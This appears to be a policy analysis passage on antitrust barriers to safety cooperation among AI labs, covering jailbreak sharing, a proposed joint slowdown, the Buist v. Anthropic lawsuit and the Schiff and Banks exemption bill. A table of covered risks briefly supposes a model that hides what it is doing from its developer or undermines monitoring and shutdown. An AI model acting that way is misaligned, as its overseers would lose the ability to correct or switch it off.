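Schnabel and Crane argue that fear of antitrust law is a central reason the labs don't cooperate more. In their account, the law is too unclear for a lab's lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts elsewhere, and busy researchers may not bother to seek permission. Small companies have even less time for legal review, and business review letters often take months. Schnabel and Crane quote a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would block significant cooperation among ordinary employees unless they had guidance or a safe harbour. Schnabel and Crane are advocates who have developed a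 proposal for legislation, but Meserole's testimony supports them.

Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The labs' conduct partly supports his view. Forum members have exchanged jailbreaks, and four large companies are working on one severity scale. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Felstead notes that they used only models already on sale, possibly because they feared that testing unreleased ones would draw regulators' attention.

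Antitrust law also can't explain much of how the labs treat outside researchers. It doesn't require a lab to forbid a researcher from warning its competitors, or to ignore an emailed report about chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this behaviour to the labs' concern for their reputations and their fear that a written record of a flaw could help someone sue them later. Schnabel and Crane themselves accept that competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation.

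Legal caution is therefore the better explanation for the labs' silence on how to counter distillation, because joint action against it could break the law. It explains much less about their handling of jailbreaks, because each lab could fix most of the problems there by changing its own rules.

### Requests for guidance

Many groups have asked the antitrust agencies to address AI in their new guidelines on collaboration. In May, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for a safe harbour covering both AI security and AI safety, including models that behave unreliably without being attacked. It also wants the agencies to update their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which deals with technical data such as internet addresses but doesn't adequately cover jailbreaks or poisoned data. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Law Reform Institute and Alden Abbott, a former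 FTC general counsel, also asked for guidance. Abbott would not protect agreements on price or output, unjustified rules that exclude others, or exchanges of sensitive information that the collaboration doesn't need.

The Frontier Model Forum has been less specific. Its May issue brief (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections for sharing. Meserole asked for clarity on export controls as well as antitrust law, and on whether information that labs volunteer to the government could become public. The White House promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation. But FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson, whose agency would help write the guidance, has doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. He was discussing exemptions for agreed limits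 on development, a much larger request than permission to compare jailbreaks.

Guidance would help most by making the lawyers less cautious, but like a business review letter, it would not bind states or private plaintiffs. Congress passed the 2015 Act 20 months after the agencies' cybersecurity statement. Schnabel and Crane say Congress acted because the statement had left too much uncertainty, and they now support a bill by Senators Schiff and Banks that would extend the Act's approach to AI.

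*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a separate bill, published in October, from Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on. The bill would also create a roundtable of government and industry on using AI to defend critical infrastructure.

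A public definition could help the labs even without an antitrust exemption. Each lab could apply it to its own accounts and decide alone whom to block, so the labs would have less need to agree on a definition. But the bill focuses on four countries, so it would give them no guidance on US companies that distil each other's models.

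## When labs agree to hold models back

When one lab warns another about a jailbreak, both go on selling their models. In 2026 the leaders of several frontier labs began discussing a bigger step, slowing down together. A joint slowdown resembles an embargo because rivals agree to wait for the sake of safety, but it holds back a product rather than knowledge of a flaw that firms are still fixing.

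When Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood wait until 1 March to release their patches, they go on selling routers and competing on price and speed. If the four instead agreed not to launch a faster router until they were satisfied that fast routers were safe, customers couldn't buy one from any of them. Because nobody has defined "safe", this agreement would have no natural end, unlike the wait for a patch. It might also mainly protect strangers, whose systems criminals could attack with hijacked fast routers, rather than the routers' owners. This would be a much larger output restraint than the patch embargo, and a pause among frontier labs would look more like this agreement than like the embargo.

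The US government has challenged a similar agreement before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American car makers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed to delay pollution controls instead of competing to develop and install them. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. The case had little to do with prices and focused on how fast the industry improved its products.

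### Why a lab might not slow down alone

Suppose Labs A and B each have a new model ready and could spend three more months testing it. This table uses invented figures to show what each lab would gain, in millions of dollars, including the value it places on a lower risk of disaster.

| | Lab B waits | Lab B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A waits | A 55, B 55 | A 25, B 85 |
| Lab A releases now | A 85, B 25 | A 50, B 50 |

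Lab A does better by releasing whether Lab B waits (85 against 55) or releases (50 against 25). Lab B faces the same choice, so both release and get 50, although each would get 55 if both waited. An agreement they could rely on would let them both wait.

Two firms that want to fix prices are in the same position, since each gains by undercutting the other but both would earn more if they agreed not to. So the labs' need for an agreement doesn't show that the agreement is good for anyone else. A price cartel benefits only its members, while a joint testing period makes customers wait three months for a better model but may make everyone safer. Whether a court can count that wider benefit depends largely on National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978).

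### Professional Engineers

The National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics code forbade members to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that price competition would push engineers into cheap, careless work and make buildings dangerous.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether it was true. The justices held that Congress had already decided in the Sherman Act that competition is good for the public, so a court applying the rule of reason asks only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. They added that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act, and that an industry with special problems should take them to Congress.

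A broad reading of the decision is very bad for the labs, because they argue publicly that competition makes them move too fast, which is close to what the engineers argued. The Court was similarly strict in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). Lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington had refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court held that the boycott was illegal per se, even though better pay might have meant better defence.

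A narrower reading starts from the Court's 1978 remark that ethical rules can sometimes regulate and promote competition. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Court required a fuller analysis of a dentists' association's advertising limits because they might have protected patients from misleading claims. Labs could argue similarly that a bank can't easily tell whether a model will leak the bank's files, so a common test before release would help it choose among models, and a short wait to fix a failure would improve the product.

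This argument works for dangers to the model's buyers, but much less well for a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. The victims are not the customers, and the customer who wants the weapon has no complaint about the model's quality. The narrow reading therefore gives labs the least help with the risks that worry them most. One antitrust expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also doubted that courts should go further, arguing that agencies lack the expertise to weigh safety against lost competition and that doing so would invite companies to plead every other social goal.

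A court's treatment of an agreement would depend on its terms. If the labs all publish results from the same safety test and each decides alone what to do about them, a court would probably apply the rule of reason and find little harm. Holding back two models for three weeks to repair a shared weakness is close to an ordinary embargo. Agreeing to release only one major model a year, or to cap the computing power used for training, directly limits output, and a court could well condemn the agreement per se.

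### From July to September 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that the whole industry coordinate on slowing down. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably that day, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). To address the antitrust problem, Amodei suggested that the government mediate the labs' discussions, or at least issue a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or a new law.

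### Buist v. Anthropic

Four subscribers filed the class action *Buist v. Anthropic* against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. Their only claim is that the four companies broke Section 1 by agreeing to improve their products more slowly. They want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

Price-fixers usually hide their agreements, but these plaintiffs say the companies made theirs in public. According to Levine's (2026) account of the complaint in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour of the essay. Altman agreed with Amodei and committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan, and Hassabis linked the plan to an industry standards body he had proposed in July. The plaintiffs also allege private contacts, citing a working group of company representatives that had met regularly since July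 and a 15 September statement by OpenAI's global policy chief that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together for several weeks.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) helps them. A cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked each to impose minimum ticket prices. The distributors mostly complied. The Court found an illegal agreement even without proof that they had spoken to one another, because each knew that the plan needed the others and took part anyway. The essay was also an open invitation, and every reader could see who had accepted.

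The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies took part and didn't just praise an idea. This is hardest with SpaceXAI, because "Dario is right" is not a commitment and the OpenAI official's remark concerned only the other three companies. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), judges have dismissed antitrust complaints that describe similar behaviour without plausibly alleging an agreement, so the alleged working group may matter more than the posts.

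The companies can also argue that they were lobbying. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), competitors may jointly ask the government for a law that would help them, even one that harms their rivals. Amodei's request for a waiver and Altman's welcome for a federal framework fit that rule well, but Altman's remark about not waiting for legislation fits badly, because the rule protects asking the government for a restraint, not imposing one privately.

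The plaintiffs would also have difficulty proving harm. Nobody's subscription became more expensive, so they rely on what they call a quality-adjusted overcharge. Suppose a lab would have released an upgrade in January that was worth $5 a month to a typical subscriber, but an agreement delayed it until April. Each subscriber loses $15, which the law triples to $45, or $450 million for ten million subscribers. The plaintiffs would have to prove that the lab would have released the upgrade in January, that it was worth $5 a month, and that the agreement caused the delay. The lab could reply that its own tests had found a problem and that it would have waited anyway.

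The plaintiffs concede that no effect on products had appeared when they sued, because development takes months and the alleged agreement was days old. This weakens their claim for damages more than their request for an injunction, since a court can order companies to prevent a threatened harm. The plaintiffs argue that the agreement has already changed what the companies want to invest in and release.

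The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the judge scheduled the first case conference for 23 December. As of October the court had not certified a class, and it does not appear to have ruled on the merits since. An early dismissal would show only that these plaintiffs had too little evidence of an agreement, so the labs still would not know whether an actual agreement to slow down is lawful.

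The essay could in principle interest the FTC even if nobody accepted its proposal. In 2006 the commission settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, after its chief executive told financial analysts on a call how the company would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, which the FTC Act covers, though private plaintiffs can't sue under that law. But Amodei also asked for the government's involvement, which makes the essay much easier to defend than an offer to stop cutting prices.

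### What officials said, and why Meta stayed out

The labs have also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity. It is fair to question their motives, but a lab could sincerely want both safety rules and permission to limit development, since rules take years and an exemption could apply at once.

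Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that another senior US official was less dismissive, and said that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The EU antitrust chief disagreed with the labs' premise that competition increases the danger, and also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. Competition can reduce some risks, because a lab can win customers such as banks by being safer than its rivals, and a flaw in one company's model does less damage if many users have chosen another. But this works only for risks that customers notice and care about.

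European law would be a serious obstacle to a slowdown even with a US exemption. Article 101 expressly covers agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The car makers had lawfully developed the technology together, but they broke the law by agreeing not to use its full potential.

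Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, declined to join the labs' push that same week, citing legal liability and competition. Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, notes that these reasons closely match the plaintiffs' argument. Microsoft did not publicly accept the proposal either, although Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, defended the industry's new caution as responsible rather than self-interested. Neither company is a defendant. Both reasons also suit a firm that would gain customers while its rivals paused, so Meta's refusal is weak evidence about whether a pause would be wise. It does show the main practical weakness of a voluntary slowdown, which is that anyone can stay out.

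### The Schiff and Banks bill

Before the September call, Congress already had a bill that would permit joint delays. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105) on 23 July. It would create two exemptions from antitrust law, one for sharing information and help, and another for agreeing to delay or limit AI. Both would apply only to six "covered" risks.

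| Covered risk | A case it might fit |
|---|---|
| China, Russia, Iran or North Korea steals, distils, trains or deploys AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | A state-run group steals a lab's model |
| AI substantially helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | A model fills in missing steps for making a pathogen |
| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health | An agent shuts down part of a power grid |
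| AI substantially weakens the ability of those responsible to monitor, control or switch it off | A model hides what it is doing from its developer |
| AI improves itself, or helps other AI do so, in a way that creates a substantial risk of the dangers above | A lab hands most of its research to a model that its staff can't follow |
| AI is open to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of the dangers above, or that benefits one of the four countries | Attackers tamper with a model's training data |

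The list leaves out fraud, bias, job losses and harm to children who confide in chatbots. The bill would therefore not protect labs that agreed to delay a companion chatbot to keep children safe.

**Sharing.** Two or more firms could exchange information or assistance about a covered risk in good faith. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so Lab A could lend Lab B an engineer as well as send it a warning. A firm that receives help must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. Lab B's safety team could read Lab A's test results, for example, but would have to keep them from the people who plan Lab B's products. This goes well beyond the 2015 Act, which probably doesn't cover test results on dangerous capabilities.

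Under the bill, firms could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need the department's approval. The bill sets no waiting period and no limit on how long a restriction can last, so two labs could stop training the day after sending a notice and continue the pause for years.

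The bill requires the firms' purpose to be exclusive, meaning that any other purpose can play no more than an insubstantial part. Suppose Lab B's next model is six months late and Lab B agrees to a six-month pause. Lab B could lose its defence if an internal email described the pause as time to catch up. The labs would have to prove their good faith and their purpose on the balance of probabilities. Under the 2015 Act, a court must promptly dismiss a lawsuit over protected sharing, but under the bill the labs might have to hand over documents and go to trial before they knew whether the exemption applied.

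**The bar on boycotts.** As written, the bill's ban on price-fixing, market division, monopolising, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information applies only to the sharing exemption. The summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, lists boycotts among the things that stay illegal without mentioning this limit. The drafters may have had a sensible reason for the limit, since any joint delay denies customers something they want, and a ban on boycotts could therefore cancel the permission to delay.

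But the gap could matter, because the exemption covers limits on any AI, not just the participants' own models. Three of the largest cloud companies also develop AI or have invested heavily in labs. Suppose they and several labs agree to pause, and the cloud companies refuse to sell computing power to a startup that won't. They could describe this as limiting the training of AI to reduce a covered risk, and the startup's case would then depend on a court finding another motive. Congress could close the gap by protecting only limits that firms place on their own models, and by stating that nobody may cut off a lab that declines to join.

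**Secrecy.** The Justice Department would have to withhold the notices from the public, and could use them only to decide on and bring the injunction cases that the bill allows. A subscriber could not request a notice to find out why a model was late. Secrecy makes sense for a notice that describes how a model helps with weapons, but less sense for the fact that competitors have agreed to a delay, which the department could publish without revealing anything dangerous.

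**Injunctions.** The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement if the firms failed to prove their purpose, or if the government showed that the agreement would probably increase covered risks overall. A long pause might increase those risks. Meserole estimates that US models lead foreign ones by only four to six months, so a six-month pause could let Chinese labs catch up. The provision would also let an administration challenge a pause it disliked, though it would have to persuade a judge.

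### The June amendment and the defence bill

Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, had offered similar language on 18 June as an amendment to a larger House bill. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), firms would notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department. Either agency could also remove the protection if it determined that the firms were acting in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive, whereas a court makes that decision under the Senate version.

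The two texts also differ on what labs may do about delays. Latta's would have protected exchanges of information and help for "coordinating strategies" to delay AI, while the Senate text expressly protects agreements. A lawyer for cautious labs would prefer the Senate text, because a court could have read Latta's as letting labs discuss a delay but not agree to one. Latta now leads the House effort with George Whitesides, a California Democrat.

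Supporters also tried to put the exemption in the defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. She describes it as something they had sought, not as a settled part of the bill, which suggests that it was dropped in later negotiations. No version appears to have become law by early December.

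### The case for the bill and the case against

Supporters argue that the worst dangers won't stay inside one company. In *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), Sunny Gandhi of the youth-led advocacy group Encode AI says that firms able to coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". Denise Anderson of Health-ISAC, the health sector's information-sharing center, expects hospitals to benefit from warnings that labs now keep to themselves. Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, accepts that exchanges between rivals can harm competition but thinks the exemption is drafted well enough to limit the danger. Google, a defendant in *Buist*, also supports the bill.

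The conditions do address some of the usual complaints about exemptions, because labs must name a specific risk, carry the burden of proof and risk triple damages if they fail. The bill also follows the Supreme Court's 1978 advice that industries with special problems should go to Congress. And it would let labs avoid the problem shown in the payoff table, where each would rather test for longer but would lose out by doing so alone.

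Critics doubt that the labs can be trusted with this power. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the big AI companies' request for an exemption "a ruse", but also proposes a way to organise safety talks in the meantime. Several of the Chamber's experts object to exemptions in principle. One notes that US antitrust policy has long disfavoured them, and argues that the government should regulate AI in advance because the major developers have shown that they don't act on the right incentives. Another fears that new technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, and argues that officials could change guidance more easily than a statute. Only one of the experts quoted would accept either an exemption or guidance, because they think explicit coordination without one or the other would be a slippery slope.

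The critics' objections apply much more strongly to the delay exemption than to the sharing exemption, but the public debate has mostly been about sharing. None of the supporters quoted in the senators' announcement mentions delaying a model, and Schiff's summary describes only "coordinated action". Congress could pass the sharing exemption by itself, which would help labs compare dangerous test results now, and hold a separate vote on the harder question of joint delays so that lawmakers knew what they were approving.

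### Other legal routes

Labs that don't want to wait for the bill have several alternatives, none of which comfortably covers a general slowdown.

The labs could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. This would suit a narrow plan, such as a common test before release with a fixed time limit for repairs. The department would be much less likely to respond favorably to an open-ended pause, particularly under an administration that has called the labs' request moat-digging. A letter also would not have stopped the subscribers in *Buist* from suing.

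A standards body could write the common test. One of the Chamber's experts thinks such a body could handle safety within current law, and the 2004 statute that came up in the case about security testing offers some protection from the per se rule. But safety standards are easy to abuse. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against approving competing plastic conduit. Large labs could similarly write a test that only they can afford to pass.

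The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which expanded a 1984 law on joint research, requires courts to judge joint research and production ventures under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses rather than triple damages. Labs could use the law to build a shared laboratory for testing dangerous capabilities, but not to agree on a pause, because the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict what members sell or what other research they do. The government also publishes a notice of each venture, whereas the Senate bill would forbid publishing notices of delays.

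The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closer. It lets the president sponsor *voluntary agreements* among competitors when the national defence is under threat, and firms that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. Officials must supervise the work, and the Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose. In 2020 the government used the Act to let medical suppliers coordinate on scarce protective equipment. That agreement aimed to get more goods to people who needed them, so using the Act to produce less would stretch it. This route would also require a president who wants a slowdown.

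Finally, the government could set a rule for all labs. A lab that delays a model because the law requires more testing has not agreed to anything with its rivals, so Section 1 does not apply to the delay.

| Route | Could it cover a joint delay? | Protection from private lawsuits | Binds labs that refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | A narrow one, if the department agrees | None | No |
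| Standards body | Only while a model fails the common test | Rule of reason, if the body is open and balanced | No |
| 1993 Act | No, only joint research and production | Actual losses instead of triple damages | No |
| Defense Production Act | Possibly, if the president sponsors it | A defence | No |
| Schiff and Banks bill | Yes, after notice | A defence that the labs must prove | No |
| Regulation | Yes, without any agreement | Strong, for what the law requires | Yes, within its jurisdiction |

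Regulation is the only route on the list that would have included Meta. It also addresses a concern raised by Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer in *Buist*, who warned in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News that leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies could be fatal for humanity. Labs can lawfully lobby for regulation together. But a rule needs a majority in Congress, it can burden small labs more than large ones, and foreign labs can ignore it unless they sell in the United States. Regulators would also need to know what the models can do, and the labs hold most of that information. The labs could give it to regulators, and compare it with one another under the half of the bill that covers sharing, without agreeing on release dates.
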